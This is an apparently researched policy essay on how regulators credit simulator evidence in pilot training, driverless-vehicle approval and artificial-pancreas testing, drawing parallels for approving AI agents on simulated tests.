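European regulators use the term *zero flight time training* (ZFTT) for a course on a new type that takes place wholly in a simulator. The conditions are in a rule called FCL.730.A, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes in EASA's *Experience requirements and prerequisites for the issue of class or type ratings*. If *h* is the pilot's qualifying flight hours and *s* is the number of *route sectors*, the pilot can take the course when:

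- **Level C simulator:** *h* ≥ 1,500 or *s* ≥ 250
- **Level D simulator:** *h* ≥ 500 or *s* ≥ 100

A route sector is a complete flight from take-off to landing with at least 15 minutes of cruise. The experience must come from jets certified to the standard for large aeroplanes, or from turboprops that weigh at least 10 tonnes or have more than 19 passenger seats. Both types must require at least two pilots. A pilot changing between turboprops and jets needs additional simulator training.

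Suppose a pilot has 600 qualifying hours and 120 sectors. Both figures are above the Level D thresholds, so the pilot can take the course in a Level D simulator. Both are below the Level C thresholds, so if only a Level C simulator is available, the pilot must still practise take-offs and landings in the aircraft. A pilot with 3,000 hours in a nine-seat turboprop weighing less than 10 tonnes could not take the course in either simulator, because none of those hours count.

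Pilots have to meet only one threshold, which helps those who make many short flights. A pilot whose flights last two hours reaches 250 sectors after only 500 hours. Giving credit for sectors seems sensible, since the course omits landings in the aircraft and every sector ends with a landing. But two pilots share the work on each flight, and the definition of a sector does not require the pilot to have made the landing.

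US rules would be more lenient for the 600-hour pilot. If the pilot had an unrestricted rating on another jet of the same class, they could take the whole US test in a Level C simulator. The two systems accept the same kinds of evidence but set different thresholds, so where exactly to set them is probably a matter of judgment.

BAA Training's *Zero Flight Time Training (ZFTT)* replaces practice in the aircraft, or *base training*, with four hours in a simulator on a single day. Pilots can take it only if they have passed the type-rating test and an airline employs them.

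The pilot then begins *line flying under supervision* (LIFUS). The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1178/2011* (2011), as it stood in January 2020, uses this term for airline flights after a ZFTT course and for supervised flights that a particular aircraft's qualification requirements call for. Those requirements can initially restrict a new type rating to flights with an instructor, who signs for the hours. The pilot must complete the specified hours before the restriction ends.

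Jordan's Civil Aviation Regulatory Commission (CARC) spells out the airline's role in rules based on an older European model. CARC's *Approval of Airplane Zero Flight Time Type Rating Training Courses* restricts approval to training organisations that belong to an airline or have an arrangement with one. The pilot can use the new rating only at that airline until the supervised flying is complete. The former European rule, *Approval of Aeroplane Zero Flight Time Type Rating Training Courses*, also required an airline to have operated a type for at least 90 days before its pilots could learn that type this way. An airline with a new type of aircraft may have nobody who knows it well enough to supervise, so its pilots had to wait for the credit however good their simulator was.

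The European Commission's new simulator rules leave the thresholds in FCL.730.A unchanged. Under those rules, Levels C and D differ only in sound, vibration and the outside view, so these three features substitute for 1,000 hours of experience, or 150 sectors. It seems unlikely that anyone measured this equivalence, and a regulator of agents should not expect to find a precise one either.

### Why beginners get so little

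Student pilots receive far less credit. From 30 April 2028, an applicant for a European private helicopter licence will need at least 45 hours of instruction, including 25 *dual* hours, in which an instructor flies with the student. The student can complete 5 dual hours in a simulation device, or 10 under stricter conditions. At least half of the 10 must be in a device that represents the helicopter used for the test, and the training organisation must show the authority that this device suits its course.

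Even with the maximum credit, the student spends 35 hours in a real helicopter. At least 10 of those hours are supervised solo flying, including a flight of at least 185 km with landings at two other aerodromes. For the more limited light aircraft licence, the student can do 5 of the 40 hours in a device, which must represent the helicopter used for the test.

The 10-hour limit applies however good the simulator is, so a student who trained in a perfect copy of the helicopter would still have to fly the other 35 hours. One likely reason helicopter students get less credit than ZFTT pilots is that ZFTT pilots have already landed large aircraft many times and only need to learn how the new one differs. The helicopter student has to learn everything, including things a simulator may not teach well, such as staying calm when alone in bad weather.

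Some simulator training adds to a pilot's required flying and does not replace any of it, so it is not credit in the sense used here. For example, European pilots must normally complete a course in working as a crew before their first rating on a multi-pilot aeroplane, and they may have as little as 70 hours in command when they apply for that rating. The course includes 20 hours of practical work, all in a simulator or simpler trainer, on top of the required flying.

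The European Commission's 2026 rules require pilots to use a simulator to practise for wind shear, a landing with a jammed stabiliser (the surface that keeps the nose steady), and an engine failure on take-off when the aircraft is already moving too fast to stop.

Pilots can learn parts of a type-rating course, such as how to operate the fuel system, on simple equipment that no regulator has qualified as a simulator, but that time does not count towards the course's minimum simulator hours.

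### Credit depends on experience as well as fidelity

| Pilot | Simulated part | Real experience needed first | What remains in the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| US applicant for a jet rating who meets none of the five conditions | Whole test, at Level C or D | None of the five kinds listed in Section 61.64 | 25 observed hours before commanding the type |
| US airline captain changing to another jet | All training and checking, at Level C or D | Service on another jet | 25 supervised hours, a line check and 100 hours of consolidation |
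| European ZFTT pilot, Level C | Whole course | 1,500 hours or 250 sectors | LIFUS |
| European ZFTT pilot, Level D | Whole course | 500 hours or 100 sectors | LIFUS |
| European private helicopter student | Up to 10 of 45 hours | None | At least 35 hours, including solo flights |

Credit generally increases with both the simulator's fidelity and the pilot's real experience. Each can partly replace the other, as the ZFTT thresholds show, but high fidelity cannot fully make up for inexperience. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1178/2011* (2026) defines "credit" as the recognition of earlier experience or qualifications. In airline service, even the most experienced pilot trained in the best simulator must still fly the new type under supervision.

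The main complication is that the US applicant in the first row can take the whole test in a simulator without the listed experience, but the FAA then withholds the right to command. Experience can therefore affect both how much simulated work counts and how much a regulator lets the pilot do after passing.

An agent that has never handled a real case is closest to the helicopter student. Its developer may have an excellent test environment, but neither the developer nor the regulator has seen how its simulated performance compares with its work on real accounts. Aviation offers good precedents for reducing live trials when an agent already has a record in similar work, but much less support for skipping them before a first deployment. The closest precedent for a new agent is probably the US limitation, under which a pilot who has passed in a simulator starts in a restricted role and earns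 the remaining privileges under observation.

A regulator would also need a suitable unit of experience. Flight hours are a fair measure for a pilot, who can fly only one aircraft at a time, but a developer could run 1,500 copies of an agent for an hour and report 1,500 hours of experience. Completed cases would be a better measure, much as a route sector must include both a take-off and a landing. Even then, 10,000 nearly identical password resets would provide little evidence of how the agent handles a disputed payment.

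### New aircraft still have to fly

These credits are all for pilots learning to fly existing aircraft. Manufacturers and authorities still test new designs in flight. The European Commission's aircrew regulation requires the pilot in command to hold a special flight test rating for certain flight tests of large aeroplanes awaiting certification. Applicants need at least 1,000 flight hours in that category of aircraft, including 400 in command, and must complete a dedicated course. A training simulator could not replace these test flights, because its builders rely on data from them.

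It is not obvious whether an AI agent is more like the pilot or the aircraft. In a simulated test, the agent is real and only its surroundings are artificial, as with a pilot in a simulator. But an agent built on a new model is also like a new aircraft before its first flight, because nobody has yet observed it in ordinary use. Zero flight time training (ZFTT) is a precedent for experienced pilots who are learning an aircraft that test pilots have already flown. Neither condition holds if a developer cites ZFTT to justify releasing a new kind of agent without live trials.

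## Evidence that simulator training transfers to the aircraft

The credit rules rest largely on judgment, but researchers can measure how much flying time a simulator saves. They train one group of pilots partly in a simulator and another entirely in the aircraft, then compare how many flying hours each group needs to reach the same standard. *Transfer* is the effect of simulated practice on later performance in the aircraft. It can be negative if pilots learn something in the simulator that makes them fly worse.

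### The transfer effectiveness ratio

The usual measure is the *transfer effectiveness ratio*, the number of aircraft hours saved for each hour in the simulator:

ratio = (aircraft hours needed without the simulator − aircraft hours needed with it) ÷ simulator hours.

Suppose students normally need 45 hours in the aircraft to pass their test, but need only 40 after 10 hours in a simulator. The simulator has saved 5 aircraft hours, so the ratio of hours saved to simulator hours is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. Total training time rises from 45 to 50 hours, but the course may still be cheaper because simulator hours usually cost less.

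The ratio changes with the amount of simulator time. Povenmire and Roscoe measured this at the University of Illinois in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer* (1972). They randomly assigned beginners to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a Link GAT-1, a simple trainer for light aircraft, alongside lessons in a Piper Cherokee. The results cover the 46 of 65 students who passed the final flight check.

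| Trainer hours | Average aircraft hours to pass | Aircraft hours saved | Ratio for all trainer hours | Ratio for the added hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 40.3 | 5.2 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 6.8 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The last column divides the extra saving by the extra trainer time. Increasing trainer time from 7 to 11 hours saved only another 0.69 hours of flying, a ratio of 0.69 ÷ 4 = 0.17. The overall ratio of 0.68 is higher because it averages these last four hours with the earlier ones, which saved much more flying time.

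The return on trainer time probably falls because students first learn what the trainer teaches well, such as controlling the aircraft by its instruments. Further practice of those skills adds less, and the skills students still lack are increasingly ones they can learn only by flying. An hour in even a crude trainer could save more than an hour of training in the aircraft because students in a trainer don't have to taxi or fly to a practice area.

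A school should stop adding trainer hours when the next one costs more than the flying it saves. With an instructor, the trainer cost $16 an hour and the Cherokee $22, so another trainer hour was worthwhile only if it saved at least 16 ÷ 22 = 0.73 hours of flying. Povenmire and Roscoe put the stopping point between the fourth and fifth hours. If the aircraft had cost ten times as much as the trainer, the threshold would have been 0.1, and even the last four hours would have been worthwhile. Jets are very expensive to fly, which helps explain why airlines use simulators so heavily.

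A regulator that lets ten simulator hours replace ten flying hours in effect assumes a ratio of 1, or one flying hour saved per simulator hour. In the Illinois study, seven simulator hours saved about seven flying hours, but eleven saved fewer than eleven. This gives some support to low caps on beginners' simulator credit, although a study of one old trainer is weak evidence about modern devices.

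The exact figures are also open to doubt. The pass rate was 93 percent in the 3-hour group but 59 percent in the 11-hour group. Povenmire and Roscoe calculated that differences this large could easily be due to chance. But if the 11-hour group lost more of its slow learners, its average would look better than it should.

They also estimated when each student's scores on earlier checks reached the passing standard. The average savings were similar, at 4.6, 6.2 and 7.2 hours, but individual students varied so much that differences this large would arise by chance 29 percent of the time, compared with 0.14 percent for the flight-check times. Students could rarely take the final check before about 25 hours or after the end of term, which made each group look more uniform than it was.

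An earlier Illinois experiment suggests that the ratio depends on more than the device. In 1969, 11 hours in the same model of trainer saved 11 hours of flying, compared with 7.2 hours in 1972 on a similar measure. The difference could be chance, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that the instructors' attitudes caused it. The instructors presented the trainer to students with enthusiasm in 1969, when it was new, but by 1972 they had lost patience with its breakdowns.

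The ratio also doesn't measure the value of training that nobody would attempt in an aircraft. Simulating severe wind shear saves an airline no flying hours, because pilots would otherwise not practise it at all.

### Cockpit motion and the value of realism

Cockpit motion is a good test of whether a more realistic simulator produces more transfer to the aircraft, because motion is expensive and pilots tend to find it convincing. A full flight simulator usually stands on six powered legs that tilt and shift the cockpit, but they can reproduce only the beginning of a long acceleration before they reach the end of their range.

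*Effects of Visual, Seat, and Platform Motion* (Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and colleagues, 2009) summarises three experiments by the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center on whether this motion helps airline pilots. The researchers tested pilots in Level C or D simulators with the motion on or off, then tested both groups again with it on. They chose tasks in which a sudden movement should alert the pilot, mainly engine failures around take-off. To hide the purpose of the study, they started the motion system as usual before fading it out, and many pilots never noticed that it was off.

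The first experiment tested captains from regional airlines in a turboprop simulator. On their first attempt, motion made no difference to how they handled an engine failure when they had to continue the take-off. After training, there were a few small differences between the pilots trained with motion and those trained without it, but they did not consistently favour motion. For example, the pilots trained with motion kept closer to the right speed but reversed the rudder pedals more often.

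The researchers then noticed that the simulator's sideways acceleration was much weaker than its flight model calculated. Data from eight other Level C and D simulators suggested that this was typical. For the second experiment, they worked with NASA to improve the motion of a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Pilots with motion now pressed the rudder pedal less than half a second sooner after one type of engine failure, but did not fly more precisely. The other group reacted just as quickly once it had motion too. After another type of engine failure, the pilots trained with motion were 0.8 seconds slower.

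Both groups had flown the real aircraft, so they might already have known how it moved. In *The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots*, Bürki-Cohen and Go therefore tested recent hires who were straight from ground school and new to the aircraft, using a Level D Boeing 717 simulator. As before, there were signs of a slightly faster pedal response with motion, and the difference disappeared once all the pilots had motion.

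Critics pointed out that the researchers tested pilots in a simulator with motion instead of an aircraft, and a simulator cannot reproduce everything that pilots feel in flight. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues replied that pilots trained without motion did just as well as those trained with it when they first flew with it, so motion could hardly play a major role in training. This is good evidence about the motion platforms that airlines buy, but weaker evidence about motion in general, since even the improved simulator was far from a real aeroplane.

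In France, six employees of the aviation authority earned a turboprop type rating after training in a simulator with a moving seat but no motion platform. Instructors judged that the six flew the real aircraft as well as typical trainees. Another 16 pilots followed. The trial showed that pilots could qualify this way, but because it had no comparison group at this stage, it could not show whether a motion platform would have made them slightly better.

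The research influenced regulation. The FAA proposed stricter motion standards for Part 60, but dropped the minimum movements, speeds and accelerations after the industry questioned whether they would improve training. In a 2024 review for the US Army's aviation procurement office, *Optimizing Simulation Fidelity for Cost-Effective Aviation Training*, Zais, Sowles and colleagues also challenged conventional assumptions about motion.

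Pilots may sometimes need to feel the aircraft move. As a wing approaches a stall, turbulent air often shakes the aircraft, and this *buffet* may be the only clear warning. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016) describes a study in a 737-800 simulator with much stronger buffet than usual. All ten test pilots who had stalled a real 737 said that it was important to reproduce the strong shaking. Their opinion is not a measurement of transfer, but it suggests that a feature is worth simulating when it gives pilots information they can't get another way. Motion adds little after an engine failure, when the pilot can already see the nose swing and the instruments change.

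### American Airlines 587

In November 2001, an American Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed shortly after leaving New York, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. The aircraft had flown into the wake of a Boeing 747, and the first officer responded by pushing the rudder pedals hard from side to side until the tail fin broke off. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, concluded that these rudder movements were unnecessary. According to the NTSB's *AA587 findings* (2022), the design of the rudder system and parts of the airline's training programme contributed to them.

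Pilots use an airliner's rudder mainly to keep the nose straight, such as when an engine fails or during a crosswind landing. The rudder can also roll the aircraft, but only after a delay, because it first swings the nose to one side. Air then meets the aircraft at an angle, and this *sideslip* produces the roll. The aircraft can therefore keep rolling one way after the pilot has pushed the opposite pedal. A pilot who does not expect the delay may push harder and reverse too late, which can put very large forces on the tail fin. On Flight 587, these forces reached about twice the maximum that engineers expected in service.

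In the airline's simulator exercise for recovering from extreme bank angles, instructors told pilots they were taking off behind a 747. The simulated aircraft rolled about 10 degrees one way, then more than 90 degrees the other. To make sure it rolled this far, the airline had programmed the simulator to ignore the control wheel and rudder pedals until 10 seconds had passed or the bank reached 50 degrees. Pilots did not know this, and instructors commonly told them to react quickly.

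The NTSB had six pilots fly the exercise with techniques that ranged from turning the wheel partway without using the rudder to applying both fully. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees for every prescribed technique. Pilots who trained on the exercise therefore could not learn from it that one technique worked better than another, or that large rudder inputs could be dangerous. They might instead have concluded that it was best to apply full control at once and wait.

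The scenario was misleading in other ways too. In wake encounters that pilots of similarly large airliners had reported, the bank was usually no more than 30 degrees and never more than 60. The simulator's rudder pedals moved too far. At 240 knots, the real A300-600 should have limited pedal travel to 7.9 degrees, but pilots in the simulator reached between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees, partly because the software modeled the control cables as too stretchy.

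People inside and outside the airline had warned of the danger. In 1997, an Airbus test pilot said that training simulators were especially inaccurate at large sideslip angles. That May, a senior manager at American Airlines wrote that training in simulators that did not behave like the aircraft was likely to give pilots false confidence. Later that year, representatives of Boeing, Airbus and the FAA called the airline's training programme "excellent" overall, but criticised its emphasis on using the rudder to control roll. The airline replied that it did not teach pilots to use the rudder first, and that in its video it told them to apply rudder smoothly and in small amounts.

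It is hard to know how much the simulator contributed, because the first officer tended to overreact to wake turbulence and the airline's classroom lessons also encouraged using the rudder. When a captain questioned his rapid rudder movements on a 1997 flight, he insisted that he was following the training programme's instructions. But the NTSB claimed only that the simulator exercise "could have" given him a false idea of wake turbulence and how to respond to it.

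The NTSB also suggested that simulators without motion, or even simple computer displays, might be better for teaching pilots about upsets because they were less likely to give wrong information. In its *AA587 recommendations* (2022), the NTSB asked the FAA to determine which devices were appropriate. This goes further than the Volpe result because it suggests that extra realism may be unnecessary and may also make a wrong lesson more convincing.

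### Colgan Air 3407

In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed, killing 50 people. The captain had responded to the stall warning by pulling the control column back, when he should have lowered the nose to reduce the wing's angle of attack.

The aircraft also had a *stick pusher*, which automatically pushes the column forward. According to the FAA's reconstruction from the accident data, the wing stalled at an angle of attack of about 14 degrees, and the aircraft rolled to about 50 degrees of bank. The stick pusher first activated at about 17.5 degrees. The captain repeatedly pulled against it, and the angle of attack peaked at about 27 degrees, about 13 degrees past the stall.

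Simulators of the time were poorly suited to training pilots for this situation. Regulators checked the speed at which a simulator stalled but paid little attention to how it handled beyond the stall warning. A simulator could therefore pass even if it lacked the shaking, rolling and loss of control response that help pilots recognise a stall. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2014) describes a working group formed in March 2010, a year after the crash. The group advised airlines not to train to or beyond the stall in existing simulators that had not been tested and validated for it.

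Pilots mostly practised recovering at the first warning instead. The FAA's test standards called for "minimal loss of altitude", and in 2010 the agency issued an alert that people might be misinterpreting this phrase. A pilot determined not to lose altitude may be reluctant to lower the nose.

The evidence that the simulator contributed to the crash is weaker for Colgan than for American 587. The FAA concluded only that poor simulator fidelity, or an inability to practise certain tasks, "may have been a contributing factor" in a group of accidents that included Colgan. A better simulator might not have prevented the crash, but existing simulators gave pilots little chance to experience a full stall safely.

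### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, a faulty angle-of-attack reading activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser. Pilots could cut off the stabiliser's electric motor and turn a wheel by hand instead, but at high speed the force of the air could make the wheel extremely hard to turn.

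In May 2019, Boeing acknowledged that it had corrected the software in 737 MAX simulators because they did not reproduce some flight conditions. The simulators had understated the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel at high speed. A pilot who practised in one could have underestimated how hard the wheel would be to turn in the aircraft.

This flaw probably mattered less than the lack of simulator training. Pilots who flew the previous 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer course, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In 2020 the FAA required pilots to complete simulator sessions that covered an MCAS activation before flying the MAX again.

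### The 2016 rule

After the Colgan crash, Congress required airlines to train pilots in full stalls and upsets. An upset is an unintended extreme attitude, such as a bank of more than 45 degrees. In 2016, the FAA added simulator standards for this training to Part 60, along with standards for icing, gusty crosswinds and bounced landings. Airlines that wanted to use existing simulators for these tasks had until March 2019 to make them meet the new standards. The FAA estimated that the rule would cost about $81 million in total.

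CAE, a simulator manufacturer, objected to the requirement to model the aircraft to 10 degrees beyond the stall, because a pilot who recovers properly reduces the angle of attack at once. The NTSB replied that most stall accidents and incidents it had investigated peaked about 10 degrees past the stall, and that the Colgan aircraft had reached 13. The FAA kept the 10-degree requirement. It wanted the simulator to keep responding plausibly while a trainee made mistakes for several seconds, and it expected the instructor to step in before a trainee repeated the whole Colgan sequence.

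It is difficult to obtain data for this part of flight. Embraer, a Brazilian manufacturer, pointed out that some test aircraft need a tail parachute to stall safely, and that opening it changes the recovery the engineers want to measure. The FAA agreed not to require flight tests at angles of attack where they would be unsafe. It accepted several kinds of evidence instead:

- existing flight-test data up to the stall
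- results from engineering simulators
- models based on aerodynamic analysis, including some from firms other than the aircraft manufacturer
- the judgment of a pilot who had stalled the real aircraft

The FAA also relaxed its standard for how closely a simulator must match the aircraft in a stall. An aircraft may stall differently each time, because small changes in its starting condition have large effects. Requiring the simulator to roll exactly 10 degrees left is of little use if the real aircraft sometimes rolls 20 degrees right. The simulator needs to roll in some direction, so that the trainee learns to lower the nose before trying to level the wings. The rule therefore requires behaviour close enough to the aircraft type for pilots to learn how to enter and recover from a stall.

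The French manufacturer Dassault worried that any extrapolation beyond the flight data could be badly wrong. The FAA answered that engineers already used known physics to fill gaps elsewhere in a simulator. It let data suppliers declare where their model was unreliable, so that instructors could use the simulator only for certain stalls. This is a reasonable compromise, but the physics is most complicated near a stall, so the success of this gap-filling in ordinary flight is limited evidence that it will work near a stall.

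The pilot's judgment is therefore an important check. The evaluating pilot must have stalled an aircraft covered by the same type rating, unless the sponsor cannot find such a person and the FAA approves an alternative. Stalling another simulator does not count, even one already qualified for full stalls, apparently because the FAA wanted at least one link to the real aircraft. The pilot can do the evaluation in an engineering simulator, but the sponsor must then show with measurements that the training simulator reproduces the same model.

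The icing standards make a similar trade-off. A simulator must reproduce the aerodynamic effects of ice that the real aircraft shows. Developers can model these effects through engineering analysis and adjust the result with an expert pilot's help; flight-test data are not required.

### Outside the checked range

AGARD, NATO's advisory group on aerospace research, had warned about these problems years before any of these crashes. Its *Aircraft and Sub-system Certification by Piloted Simulation* (1994) advises everyone who relies on a simulation to ask which conditions flight tests have confirmed, and how far to trust it outside them. It notes that engineers often adjust training simulators until they feel right to pilots. This may be acceptable for tasks where somebody has compared the simulator with the aircraft, but it can cause trouble when instructors later change the course and take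 the simulator into new conditions. The upset exercise at American Airlines fits this description well. A simulator is reliable evidence only in the conditions where someone has checked it, and outside them it may teach pilots the wrong response.

AGARD is stricter about using simulators to approve aircraft than to train pilots. After training, a pilot can usually compare the simulator with the aircraft. If an authority approves an aircraft's behaviour on simulation alone, an airline pilot may be the first to discover an error, in flight. AGARD therefore rejects adjustments made just to satisfy pilots and considers pilots' approval necessary but not sufficient. Similarly, if a regulator approves an AI agent on simulated tests, the agent's users could be the first to discover an error.

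## Regulators that already accept simulated tests of automated systems

Regulators already accept some simulated tests of software that makes its own decisions. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved rules for driverless vehicles under which simulation supplies part of the safety evidence. In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulator of people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal trials of insulin-dosing software. Simulation did not replace all real-world testing in either case.

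### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

The UN rules come in two versions with matching technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle, and these countries generally recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. On 24 June 2026, twelve parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, voted for the global regulation and three abstained, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

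The rules have little legal force so far. Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to Regulation No. 185 (United Nations, 2026). It takes effect when that period ends, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. The global regulation isn't binding until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for comments from the US road safety regulator, describes a procedure that requires a country to explain in writing if it decides not to do so. No authority can yet have approved a vehicle under Regulation No. 185, so nobody knows how well its approvals will predict safe driving.

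Manufacturers have to show that an automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They start from the system's *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. If a taxi drives only in one city and never in snow, its manufacturer doesn't need to provide evidence about how it handles mountain passes.

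The manufacturer then gathers evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, which make up for one another's weaknesses. Simulation can repeat a dangerous event, such as a child running out from behind a van, with thousands of variations. A test track can stage a few versions of it with real brakes and a dummy. Public roads produce events that nobody thought to simulate, but the dangerous ones are rare. Together, the tests have to cover the operational design domain. In *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring this coverage, calls the regulation the first global one to require such evidence.

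The manufacturer sets out the results in a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe enough in its domain. Suppose one claim is that the car gives way to pedestrians on unlit crossings. The evidence might be 5,000 simulated runs, 40 runs on a track and a record of night drives in the city. The manufacturer would also have to show that the simulated camera performs about as well in the dark as the real one, because otherwise the simulated runs would prove very little.

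The drafters preferred this approach to a fixed list of tests. According to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafting group's Japanese co-chair said that the drafts relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use. An authority has to judge whether a safety case is convincing, whereas it can measure whether a flight simulator's lift-off speed is within 3 knots of the aircraft's.

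That flexibility makes the rules easier to apply to new designs but harder to enforce. In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) argued that comparing a system with a hypothetical good driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment. This is mainly a risk in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA investigates defects once the vehicles are on the road. Regulation No. 185 reduces the risk by having an authority assess the safety case before approval.

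### When simulated driving counts as evidence

Manufacturers simulate driving with a *toolchain*, a set of linked programs that represent the vehicle, its sensors, the road and other road users. Under the UN rules, they have to show that these tools are credible before relying on the results. A late amendment to the global regulation requires them to document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Sidley writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the authority can also ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

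The EU's earlier rules for driverless vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), take a similar approach and have a separate part on the credibility of virtual toolchains. An assessor considers what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether the toolchain suits the vehicle's operational design domain. Checking that the toolchain suits the domain resembles the FAA's practice of qualifying a flight simulator only for listed tasks.

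The EU rules distinguish *verification*, which checks that the programs calculate correctly, from *validation*, which checks that their results match the real world. A program that solves the equations for tyre grip correctly but uses an unrealistic friction value for wet roads would pass verification and fail validation. The manufacturer must also estimate how uncertain the simulated results are.

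*AVS #6*, a guide to the EU rules by the simulation company Claytex, explains that manufacturers have to validate each part of the toolchain separately and then the whole system. A small error in one part can change the test result. Suppose the simulation models a car's brakes perfectly, and the car needs 15 metres to stop when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. If the simulated camera detects the pedestrian at 18 metres but the real one does so at 14, the car stops with 3 metres to spare in simulation but hits the pedestrian on a real road.

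Real tests provide evidence about the vehicle and data for validating the simulation. Without them, a manufacturer would have nothing to compare its simulation with. This seems to be the firmest limit on how much real testing simulation can replace, and it would apply to an AI agent too.

Regulators have not settled how much to rely on a simulation with a given level of credibility. UN experts are discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations, and the UK and the European Commission have made a proposal that builds on Regulation No. 185. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, safety margins and the qualifications of the assessors among the open questions. With a safety margin, a vehicle would have to perform better in simulation than it must in a physical test. For example, if simulated stopping distances can be up to 2 metres too short, a car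 that must stop within 40 metres would have to stop within 38 in simulation.

### The authority's own tests

The authority can check the manufacturer's evidence with confirmatory tests. The guidance for these tests is still a draft, which the UN forum could adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

In April 2026, the European Commission proposed that the assessor choose test scenarios based on the system's design, its operational design domain and the claims in the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal would let the assessor test the system inside its domain, at the boundary or outside it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed letting an authority point out situations missing from the manufacturer's tests and ask for more evidence, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The authority could also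 vary the existing scenarios to check that the manufacturer had not presented only the favourable ones.

Under the Commission's proposal, the confirmatory tests could be virtual if they stayed within the toolchain's capabilities. Virtual tests could catch selective or inaccurate reporting at low cost. But an authority that ran them on the manufacturer's toolchain would repeat any error in it. In the example above, the simulated car would stop in time for the authority too, and only a physical test could show that the real camera detects the pedestrian too late.

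SAE's proposed guidance makes an exception for real-world tests, which GlobalAutoRegs describes as impossible to replicate precisely. An authority can rerun a simulation from the same starting conditions or set up the same dummy on a track. On a public road, it can only drive the vehicle again in different traffic and check whether it behaves as the safety case predicts.

Manufacturers must still include real-world driving in their evidence. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists it alongside simulation and track testing. A good simulation toolchain can reduce the amount of road driving a manufacturer needs, but cannot replace it entirely.

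In September 2026, the UK reported that Regulation No. 185 contains some requirements without specific provisions for assessing them, and some assessment provisions that match no requirement. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists these mismatches among the issues for the next phase of drafting. A drafter of rules for AI agents could avoid the problem by writing each requirement together with its test.

### What manufacturers report after approval

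According to Consumer Reports, the draft rules require evidence collection to continue after approval. Manufacturers must promptly notify the authority of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical events, and report periodically on broader trends. The vehicle must also store safety-relevant data.

Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to collect more than a count of crashes, including whether the vehicle was outside its operational design domain, whether a remote operator was involved and how many miles the system had driven. Ten crashes in 100,000 miles is a rate 1,000 times higher than ten crashes in 100 million miles. Reports on AI agents would need a similar denominator, such as the number of cases handled.

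Serious crashes are rare, so an authority could also learn from more frequent warning signs, such as near misses. The European Commission presented research to the UN drafting group on measures such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. The researchers used recorded drives with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They scored each measure by its *area under the curve*, the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The drivers were human, so the measures might work less well for automated vehicles.

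### A diabetes simulator in place of animal trials

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An *artificial pancreas* combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and software that sets the insulin dose. Too much insulin can make a person lose consciousness, so developers used to test the software on animals before trying it on people.

The simulator that the FDA accepted in 2008 came from the universities of Virginia and Padova. It contained 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. In a simulated trial, a virtual patient eats a meal and the model calculates the rise in glucose. The simulator adds typical sensor errors to the reading, and the software uses that imperfect reading to choose a dose. The simulated pump delivers the dose, and the model calculates how the patient's glucose responds. *In Silico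 Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, 2009) describes a version that imitates three commercial sensors and two pumps.

The reference data came largely from people without diabetes. According to Visentin, a researcher who worked on later versions, the developers built the original model from measurements of 204 healthy subjects. They had glucose and insulin levels, and also estimates of how quickly glucose entered and left the blood. Without those estimates, a model could exaggerate the effects of both meals and insulin and still produce the right glucose level, but it would predict the wrong level as soon as the software changed the dose.

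The developers adapted the model to type 1 diabetes and compared it with clinical records. They checked whether the virtual patients varied realistically in how far a unit of insulin lowered their glucose. They also reproduced glucose records from children in earlier trials and from studies in which researchers deliberately lowered adults' glucose. Kovatchev reports that the simulator adequately represented how glucose changes after meals in people with type 1 diabetes. This is weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate for exercise or illness, which also affect glucose.

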